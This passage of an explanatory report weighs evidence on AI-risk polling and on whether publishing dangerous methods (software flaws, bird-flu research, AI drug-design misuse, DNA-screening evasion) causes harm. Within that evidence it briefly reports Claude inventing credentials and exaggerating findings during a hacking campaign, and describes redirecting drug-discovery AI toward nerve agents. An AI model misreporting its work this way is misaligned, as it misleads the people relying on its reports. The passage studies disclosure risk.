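| 1% | Impossible |
| 10% | 54% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 69% | 8% |

No experiment on AI risk suggests that one text can change the minds of half its readers. A study that reaches a tenth of the population will therefore not measurably change the results of an ordinary poll, even if it persuades people as well as the best essays do. Flat polls after a study appears are not evidence that it had no effect. If a poll jumps after a little-read paper comes out, something else almost certainly caused the jump.

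Pollsters could improve their chances of detecting an event's effect by questioning the same people before and after it, as some experimenters do. They could also ask who had heard of the event and compare how opinions changed among those who had and those who hadn't. People who follow AI news differ from people who don't, but measuring each person's earlier opinion would remove part of that difference. Even so, a panel of a few thousand people would probably be too small to detect an effect of half a point.

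### Did concern about loss of control halve?

Campaigners disagree about the longer trend. In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that concern about losing control of AI was holding steady at around 60% in various polls. They cited a 2023 survey by the British government's science and technology department and the Seismic Foundation's own survey of June 2025. Other campaigners have cited Seismic's survey to claim that concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years.

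Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) announced that survey, which covered more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. Trippenbach and one other member of his team work for Seismic. The team was arguing that warnings about extinction don't work, and a collapse in concern would have been their best evidence. They described concern as steady instead, which is a reason to doubt that their survey showed a collapse. The 67% figure for 2023 probably came from a different organisation's survey, with its own wording and set of countries.

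Neither claim includes the questions it is based on, but differences in wording could easily produce a 31-point gap. The next table compares Americans' answers about AI and human survival, given within about a month of one another in 2026.

| Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Public First for Politico, September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
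| Quinnipiac University, September | Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the Washington Post, October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Public First for Politico, September | AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% |

The October figure comes from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Both Quinnipiac figures come from the same question, asked of the same people at the same time. If a writer took the 73% from one report and the 38% from another, concern would appear to have fallen even though nobody had changed their mind. The difference between the 67% and 36% figures may have a similar cause.

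"Concerned" is also ambiguous. A person who considers extinction very unlikely can still be concerned about it, because the outcome would be so bad. Most people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned may have meant something like this. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser interprets the 73% as people who believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That reading is fair if the risk can be small, but the figure doesn't show that they think extinction is likely.

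Pollsters can considerably raise or lower the share of people who report worry about AI. In 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, and 76% expressed worry that machines would threaten humanity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. In YouGov's own two polls that year, which asked about the end of the human race, the figures were 46% and 43%. "Threat" covers far more than extinction, which may account for most of the gap. The preceding questions mattered much less. After people criticised the first of its own polls, YouGov repeated the question in April 2023 with different questions before it and got nearly the same result.

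How pollsters find respondents also affects the results. Roser considered only surveys that chose people at random, because anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel and some answer carelessly. In one opt-in poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, it got 3%. Careless answers most distort the results for extreme options that few people would sincerely choose. If Public First used an opt-in panel, some of the 17% who called humanity's destruction almost certain may have been clicking at random. The average across the six countries Public First polled was 12%, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll.

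YouGov's question about the end of the human race is better evidence of a trend than either campaign claim, because its wording stayed the same. Concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% at the end of 2024 and rose again in 2025, so it neither held steady nor halved. By September 2026, liberals were far more worried than in 2023, while conservatives were about as worried as before. The series asks about extinction, not loss of control, and it covers only the United States, so opinion in Europe could have followed a different course.

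### Worried, but about other things first

People who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct don't necessarily treat it as a political priority. The Argument magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). While 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high.

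If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without making AI a priority, only about 2% both expected extinction and made AI a priority. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% or so of voters made AI a priority without expecting extinction, which is between 5% and 6% of the 73% who didn't expect it. The two rates are hardly distinguishable after allowing for rounding, so expecting extinction seems to make a voter little more likely to treat AI as a priority.

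One explanation is that many people who call extinction "likely" don't believe it firmly enough to act on it. Another is that they see nothing a politician could do. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press about robots in *The Terminator* that "came back and killed everybody", and said he couldn't control how AI would develop.

Jain's poll predates the attack on Hugging Face and the September warnings, and AI may have become a higher priority for voters since then. By October, AI was prominent in the midterm election campaign, but partly because of data centres. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them, twice the share who saw a high risk of human extinction.

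## What happens after harmful methods are published

A study that warns of a danger may also show someone how to cause it. This kind of risk, which comes from spreading true information, is called an information hazard. Researchers can survey the public to measure a warning's effect, but they can rarely survey the people who misuse a publication. Software security has the best data, because antivirus companies can recognise attacks on a particular flaw and know when the flaw became public. There is much less evidence on AI and biology.

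### More attacks and faster repairs

When a software company learns of a flaw that lets outsiders break in, it can release a patch to fix it. Sometimes attackers find the flaw first and use it in secret, which is called a zero-day attack because the company has had no days to prepare. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched for such attacks in data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws that had since become public, then checked when each file had first appeared.

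Attackers had exploited 18 software flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure. In 15 of those cases, the attacks before disclosure reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

The highest figures are partly due to counts that started near zero. Bilge and Dumitras also counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. And an attack is more likely to be noticed once it starts to spread widely, so growth may sometimes have led to the disclosure. These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but they probably can't explain increases of a thousandfold or more.

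Publication also puts pressure on the company. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, estimated that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to appear at any given moment. For example, if companies had a 1% chance of patching each flaw on any given day, it would take about 69 days to patch half of the flaws. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

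The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted patch times from 2001 to 2003 that Arora's team had shared, and questioned the popular belief that publicity makes companies fix flaws faster. However, Arora and colleagues found that companies respond faster to severe flaws. If researchers tend to report those flaws privately, a simple plot will make private reports look effective even if publicity also speeds repairs.

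More attacks and faster repairs are compatible, because publication informs attackers and companies at the same moment. The total harm depends on how long each phase lasts:

total attacks = secret attacks per day × days of secrecy + public attacks per day × days until users install the patch

Suppose attackers secretly use a flaw against 10 computers a day, and publication raises this to 1,000 a day until users are safe. Users take three days to install a patch. With these invented numbers, three choices by the person who finds the flaw lead to very different numbers of attacked computers.

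| Choice | Secret attacks | Public attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once; the company needs 30 days to write a patch | 0 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| Tell only the company, which needs 60 days; then publish | 600 | 3,000 | 3,600 |
| Tell nobody; someone else publishes after 300 days, and the patch takes another 30 | 3,000 | 33,000 | 36,000 |

Telling the company first works best here, even though the patch takes twice as long to write. But if the company ignores private reports, telling it first has the same effect as telling no one. A deadline can prevent this. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public body that gives companies a protected period to release a patch. A long period weakens the pressure on the company, while a short one risks publication before the patch is ready.

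The balance also depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports RAND Corporation research on flaws that their finders had kept secret. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, and outsiders discovered only about 5.7% of them per year. When outsiders are this unlikely to find a flaw, publishing it without a patch mostly helps attackers who would not have known about it.

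Vulnerabilities in AI and biology often can't be patched the way software can. A company can't repair the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Publication may still prompt work on defences, but attackers could have the advantage for years.

### Are attacks coming sooner?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in May 2025 that the time between disclosure of a flaw and attack had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. Figures since then are mixed. The security company VulnCheck tracks flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 that the company first recorded in 2025. Attackers had exploited 28.96% of these on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6% the year before. The share fell to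 23.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | January to June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years after | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years after | 25.8% | 18.6% |

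In both periods, 38% or 39% of the flaws had been attacked by the end of the first month, but in 2026 more of those attacks came after publication. Attackers may be reacting faster to published information, perhaps with AI's help, but VulnCheck may also have learned of attacks sooner. Garrity treats the official publication date only as a proxy for when defenders learn of a flaw.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the average time from patch to first attack was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attacks began a week before the patch on average. The average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Attackers who exploit a flaw before its patch comes out can't have learned of it from the patch. The average would also be −7 if attackers exploited half of all flaws 30 days before the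 patch and the other half 16 days after it. It can therefore fall because zero-day attacks, which begin before the patch, make up a larger share, even if attackers use published information no faster than before. But the number of zero-day flaws hasn't risen steadily. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

AI has clearly increased the amount of attack code in circulation. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 pieces of it for flaws published in 2025. AI-written code made up much of the growth, though some of it didn't work. Successful attacks also seem to have increased. Rapid7, which sells protection against such attacks, reported in its *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) that confirmed exploitation of new, serious flaws rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. According to VulnCheck, the number of flaws first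 known to be attacked in the first half of 2026 was equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attacks can increase while this ratio falls if the number of published flaws is growing faster.

Anthropic reported over 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding software flaws with AI. Only 126 had become official public entries by mid-2026, and attackers were known to have exploited one of them, according to VulnCheck. This is weak evidence of what would happen if Anthropic published the rest.

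### Do attackers read AI papers?

Researchers have published thousands of papers on attacking AI systems. Many describe small changes to an image or other input that make a model produce the wrong output. The more sophisticated attacks use the model's gradients, which measure how its output changes with each part of the input.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for signs that criminals used such methods. The AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports, but searches for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned only two and six, respectively. The team also examined phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, a security company's AI detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers reviewed 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the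 detector. These used simple changes to a page's appearance, some of a kind criminals had used for decades.

This sample could have missed the best attacks. If a page had completely fooled the detector, the detector would have confidently labelled it "safe" and the researchers would never have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how the 100 pages were made, because a lucky guess and a calculation can produce similar results.

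Their explanation is that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) similarly argues that it is easier to steal a model by breaking into the computer that stores it than by sending the model carefully chosen questions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reports that some supposed real-world attacks on AI were carried out by academics with no malicious purpose. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve attacks on AI models or their training data. Neither the phishing data nor the incident database suggests that this came close to happening.

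This may have changed since then. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection systems, but it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese. One reason it gives is that attackers can't see inside the model they want to fool, but they can if the model is available for anyone to download.

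Recent threat reports describe attackers using AI more, but rarely using academic attacks on AI. Google's investigations of attacks in 2025 found malicious software that queried AI models while it ran, and thieves who extracted data from AI systems. Most breaches still began with common security gaps, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group relied mostly on freely available security testing tools.

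An attacker can run a published tool without understanding how it works, but turning an academic paper's method into a working attack may take months of engineering. The two differ in uplift, which is how much a publication adds to what a would-be attacker could already do. Threat reports rarely trace a technique to a particular paper, so they give only a rough idea of the uplift from academic research.

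### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin created forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. That December, the US government's advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals Science and Nature publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work.

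Supporters of full publication argued that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous strains in birds. Some of the information was already public because Fouchier had described his results at a conference. The board wanted legitimate researchers to receive the details privately, an early form of managed access, but nobody had a working system for this. Opponents feared that terrorists or a hostile state would copy the work. They also worried that any well-meaning laboratory that repeated the experiments could have an accident.

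Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March, the American board considered revised versions of both papers and changed its position, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The journals published both in full that spring and summer.

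Nobody has since publicly linked an attack or outbreak to either paper. This doesn't settle the dispute, because few opponents claimed that a disaster was likely in any particular decade. It also doesn't show how much the details helped officials monitor wild viruses. Measuring that would require comparing their monitoring with what they could have done without the details.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

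The bird-flu dispute was partly about whether readers could turn written instructions into a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce was harmless.

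The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the best language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, including scientific papers, textbooks and videos. Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The companies' safety filters were off, so they did not cause the poor result.

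With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure the models' effect precisely. The result is compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

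The models may have helped with parts of the work. Of the people with language models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (*p* = 0.059). The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

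For someone deciding whether to publish a method, the internet-only group matters more. Its members had a fully equipped laboratory and access to a large body of published biology, yet 71 of the 76 failed. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful single resource, perhaps because people learn laboratory skills better by watching than by reading. But since everyone had the internet, the trial can't show what difference one more paper would make. Trained biologists already have the skills that novices lack, so a published detail may be all they need.

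The conditions were also easier than in real life. The organisers supplied the materials, simplified some of the work and didn't require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks. The study covers only models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. Two of the funders, including an industry body for AI companies, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication.

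### Why misuse is hard to count

Even in software, much misuse goes unnoticed for years. Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which had never appeared in reports of zero-day attacks. Their search also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts already knew about. Biology has no equivalent of 11 million computers automatically reporting what they detect, and a state with a secret weapons programme would have good reason to hide which papers its scientists had used.

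When investigators discover an attack, they can seldom tell where the idea came from. Attackers don't disclose their sources, and two people can find the same flaw independently. Someone who copied a method from a paper might have worked it out a year later without the paper, in which case publication brought the harm forward but didn't create the threat.

Rare disasters are harder still, because a long quiet period is weak evidence that the risk is small. The highest yearly chance that remains plausible after *n* years without an event is:

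highest plausible chance = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the chance of a disaster were 19% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of 14 quiet years in a row, the time since the bird-flu papers. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but the quiet years alone can't rule it out. By the same standard, it would take about 3,000 quiet years to rule out a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000. Under Price's rule, which considers the size of a disaster as well as its probability, even that chance could be too high if the disaster were a pandemic. Estimates of such risks must therefore use other evidence, such as how many people have the skill and the motive to cause harm and how much a particular paper would help them.

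## Deciding what to publish in a study meant as a warning

A scientist who discovers a danger has to decide what to publish before anyone knows how many attacks will follow. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can cause or enable harm. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, can be dangerous. So can a general idea without any details, and drawing attention to something already public can add to the risk. Deleting the data from a paper therefore doesn't remove every hazard.

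Many warnings about AI raise no such problem. The details in Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis software gave a would-be attacker almost nothing, and they helped other researchers to repeat it. When a study does contain something dangerous, its authors have five questions to answer:

1. What does the audience need to learn?
2. Which details teach that, and which provide uplift?
3. Would attackers soon find the method anyway?
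4. Can defenders act on the information?
5. Who should review the decision?

### Can the finding do without the method?

The main argument for withholding details is that the public responds to a study's findings while attackers need its methods, so researchers can often publish the findings without the methods. Experiments support the claim about the public. Participants in a study by Brodeur and colleagues reacted about as strongly to a news report of research as to a scientist's account of it, and the most compelling text in Ward's experiment described a death that never happened.

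Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published a warning about AI misuse in a 2022 commentary in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company. A Swiss laboratory that specialises in protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had invited the company to speak about how people could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's software normally avoids molecules with high predicted toxicity, and the team made it seek them instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

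The commentary left out details of the approach, though the journal's reviewers could see them. Ekins, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, recalls that the Swiss laboratory approved the text before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more from what the authors had already censored themselves. The warning still drew interest from The Economist, the Washington Post and many other outlets, and the authors briefed the White House and received a call from the FBI. This is a single famous case, and nobody knows how a fuller version would have done, but the missing details clearly weren't necessary for attention.

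It is less clear how much the omissions protected anyone. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug discovery, points out that the team showed how easily someone could redirect such software, not how toxic the molecules were, since nobody made or tested any of them. But readers who learned how easy it was to redirect the software also learned the basic idea, which was part of the method. The team had built its software on readily available open-source programs, so a skilled chemist might have needed little more.

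The authors' caution also weakened their claim. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the biodefence scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objected that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help to develop weapons. The bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe thought the authors were obliged to stop once they had demonstrated a potential threat. Both seem right. The authors could have answered her objection only by doing more dangerous work, so they had to settle for showing that the danger was plausible.

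### Which details help whom

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) give a framework for judging whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They argue that the people who gain most from a paper are in a "Goldilocks zone", meaning they are skilled enough to apply its contents but not to discover them on their own.

Each part of a publication helps different people. Code mostly helps less skilled attackers, because experts could write it themselves after reading the paper. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, mostly help people who can't afford to train the model themselves. The next table applies this reasoning to a study of a dangerous AI capability.

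| Part of the study | Legitimate readers who need it | Attackers who gain most |
|---|---|---|
| The finding and its limits | The public and policymakers | People who hadn't thought of the idea |
| An outline of the method | Other researchers | Experts who lacked that insight |
| Code | Researchers repeating the work | People who couldn't write it themselves |
| Training data | Researchers retraining the model | People with enough computing power to retrain it |
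| Model weights | Researchers testing that exact model | People who couldn't afford to train one |

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, consider what people can do with each component of a biological AI model. Code alone may be enough for reviewers to judge a developer's contribution. A competent person with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. Someone with the code and weights has the finished model and can remove any safeguards built into it.

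Some details make a warning more believable while giving attackers little, such as the number of attempts, the failures, the results of control tests and how many milder scenarios the researchers tried first. Press summaries often leave these out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a similar distinction. Participants suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere.

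### Would attackers find it anyway?

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible text. It held back the trained weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI instead released them in stages, which let it look for misuse before each further release, and published the largest that November.

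Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of GPT-2 and published it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. Their success is good evidence that skilled people could reproduce the model, but weaker evidence that withholding the weights was pointless. A fraudster without their training could have used a finished model but not built one, and the students gave such people access to one by publishing their copy.

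OpenAI's policy therefore gained months at most, and that time helped only if someone used it to prepare. The original fear about GPT-2 is out of date because anyone can now use far more capable models, but a researcher considering a delay today still has to ask what others will do with the extra time.

Whether attackers would find a method also depends on who they are. A government may employ people who could do the research from scratch, while a small gang of fraudsters probably doesn't. Shevlane and Dafoe advise considering everyone who might misuse the work, not just the most capable.

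Researchers sometimes justify publishing by saying that another laboratory will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten laboratories could each publish because each expects the others to. This advice is good for people who write a field's rules but less helpful to a single team. If a rival's paper is already in press, holding back may prevent only a few weeks of harm. The team could contact the rival first, since both may agree to omit the same details.

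### Can defenders act on it?

Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because they can usually repair it, but other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems used in many apartment buildings and offices. He acknowledged that the only complete solution was to replace the system, which owners would have had to do building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software in many cases, because it often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals once used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of recognising colleagues by voice. Detection software may help, but attackers can learn to evade it. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, along with a detector. The articles that got past the detector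 were harder to catch afterwards, unless the researchers retrained it on many of them.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They reached this conclusion in 2020 through reasoning rather than measurements, and deliberately left out the wider benefits of science. AI agents that break into computers also exploit software flaws, which companies can patch. Whether publication makes security worse will vary from one paper to the next.

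A warning can also omit details that defenders need. Critics said this about Anthropic's report *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which described suspected Chinese state hackers' use of Claude. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that let an organisation recognise the same intruders. He also said the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

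Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Sharing them privately can be justified, because attackers who read a public list know which traces to change. But organisations without an agreement get neither the indicators nor a way to check the claims. And if the techniques were as ordinary as Beaumont said, Anthropic had little reason to keep their details secret.

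Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had stepped in and how reliable the results were. Anthropic had partly answered these questions by reporting that Claude made up credentials and exaggerated its findings, and that people checked its work at several stages. Anthropic could also have published figures on failures and human help, which would have helped readers judge how serious the threat was, probably without helping attackers much. Easterly also asked for prompts and code samples, which carry more risk because others could reuse them.

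### Managed access and trust

In managed access, researchers publish a finding openly but give data, code or methods only to people who pass some check. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues did this with a study published in Science in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. While preparing for a workshop in October 2023, Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, together with the biochemist David Baker, used AI to produce alternative genetic codes for the toxin ricin. Virtually all the sequences they sent to four DNA companies passed the screening, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2025). At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

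In this case defenders could act, because companies can update their screening software. The researchers and the journal still withheld some information. They asked a non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to decide who has a legitimate reason to see the data and software, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Readers learned that AI designs could get past the checks, but did not get the designs themselves. A biologist who doubts the result can apply to see the data and software, and the researchers don't decide who gets access.

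Under managed access, someone must pay for the vetting, and the rules can shut out people with good reasons to apply. A flu database called GISAID, for example, requires users to register with an institutional email address, which an independent scientist may not have. Carter and Butchello want clear and consistent criteria that allow for such cases. They also recommend letting people use a risky model through an online interface without downloading it. Because the developer can then monitor users and keep the safeguards in place, it can admit more of them.

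Approved users can also leak what they receive. Suppose each of 200 users has a 0.1% chance per year of leaking the material, and their chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak in a year is:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

Admitting more people makes a finding easier to check but harder to contain.

The larger worry about withholding a study's method is that people won't believe a warning they can't check. The second audit of face-analysis software shows why checking matters, since independent researchers found a much higher error rate than IBM had reported. Companies face additional doubt because some people suspect that AI leaders' warnings are marketing. It is not known how much trust a warning loses when researchers withhold their method. In Kim's experiment, readers accepted a climate message more readily when it explained how scientists had reached their conclusions. That explanation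 was written for ordinary readers, and researchers can often describe their reasoning at that level without giving instructions.

Researchers can also be open about what they have withheld. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers having outside evaluators who work inside AI companies publish a summary without the detailed evidence. The summary would state what access they had and what limited their work, so that readers could judge how much to trust it. One proposed version would let the company block the findings altogether, as long as the public still learned the assessment's purpose and dates. That would be a much weaker safeguard, since a company could use it to hide embarrassing results as well as dangerous ones.

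### A worked example

The choice can be written as a sum:

value of publishing = awareness benefit + defence gain − expected harm

Suppose a team has found a dangerous capability in an AI model. The units are invented, and publishing nothing scores zero.

| Choice | Awareness benefit | Defence gain | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 20 | 200 | −80 |
| Managed access | 98 | 15 | 20 | 93 |

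Managed access is clearly the best choice here. The public learns almost as much as it would from full publication, defenders are slightly worse off because some of them don't get the details, and most attackers never see the method.

Now suppose that attackers would almost certainly find the method soon anyway. Publication then adds much less harm, 20 units for full release and 2 for managed access. Suppose also that people distrust claims they can't check, so secrecy cuts the awareness benefit of managed access from 98 to 70. Together these changes reverse the ranking, but neither is enough alone.

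| Assumptions | Full release | Managed access |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −80 | 93 |
| Attackers would find the method anyway | 100 | 111 |
| Secrecy reduces trust | −80 | 65 |
| Both | 100 | 83 |

Full release is better whenever:

awareness lost through secrecy + defence lost through secrecy > harm prevented by secrecy

In the original case, secrecy loses 2 + 5 = 7 units and prevents 180 units of harm. With both changes, it loses 28 more units of awareness, or 35 in total, and prevents only 18 units of harm. A team that is unsure of the exact numbers can still ask whether the loss is larger than the harm prevented.

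The answer depends heavily on guesses about rare disasters. An expected harm of 200 could come from a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 20,000 units of harm. If the true chance were 0.1%, full release would have an expected harm of 20, and its total would rise from −80 to 100. Few teams can estimate such a small probability to within a factor of ten.

The estimated awareness benefit may also be too high, because most papers get no news coverage. If the team has only a one in ten chance of reaching the public, the expected benefit under the original assumptions falls to 10 for full release and 9.8 for managed access. The totals become −170 and 4.8, so managed access is barely better than publishing nothing. Scientists who justify a risky publication by the attention it will attract should first consider how likely that attention is.

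### Openness or restraint as the default

Because the numbers are so uncertain, much depends on what researchers do when they can't decide whether to publish. Supporters of openness point out that other scientists can find mistakes only in work they can see, and may also find a defence the authors missed. Participants in a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) made both points about computer-based biology. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that restricting access concentrates power, because whoever controls the material decides who may study it. A researcher at a poor university may have as much to contribute as one at a rich company but have fewer ways to prove it. Secrecy can also protect weak work and companies that want to avoid scrutiny. Springer Nature, in its policy *Dual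 Use Research of Concern*, expects the risks of publishing an otherwise acceptable paper to outweigh the benefits "only very rarely".

Supporters of restraint point out that publication is permanent, whereas a team that begins with managed access can still release everything later. Defenders may have to protect every hospital or every telephone user, while an attacker needs to find only one that is unprotected. Withholding a method from the public also hinders science less if the few laboratories that would repeat the work can apply for access. And as AI systems get better at turning written methods into working code, an outline that once helped only experts could become useful to people with less skill. Hong and colleagues' trial with biology novices was too imprecise to settle whether AI was already having a similar effect in the laboratory in 2025.

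The arguments for withholding details and for publishing them are both good, but they apply to different papers. Because publication can't be undone, withholding matters most when a method could cause very large harm that defenders can't repair. Openness matters most when a claim needs checking because it is surprising and its authors stand to gain from it, and when the method adds little to what attackers already know. If the risk is unclear, starting with limited access seems reasonable for dangerous biology, while an audit of biased software should normally be open from the start. Restrictions tend to last longer than the reasons for them, so a team that withholds something should say when it will reconsider.

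### One team can decide for everyone

Suppose five groups independently discover the same dangerous method, and it would be better for none of them to publish it. Each group judges this correctly 90% of the time and has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

Suppose five groups independently consider publishing the same dangerous method, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one publishes is about 41%, and with ten groups it rises to 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A single publication makes the method available to everyone, so the most optimistic group decides for all the others. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each of the five groups would have to reduce its error rate to about 2%.

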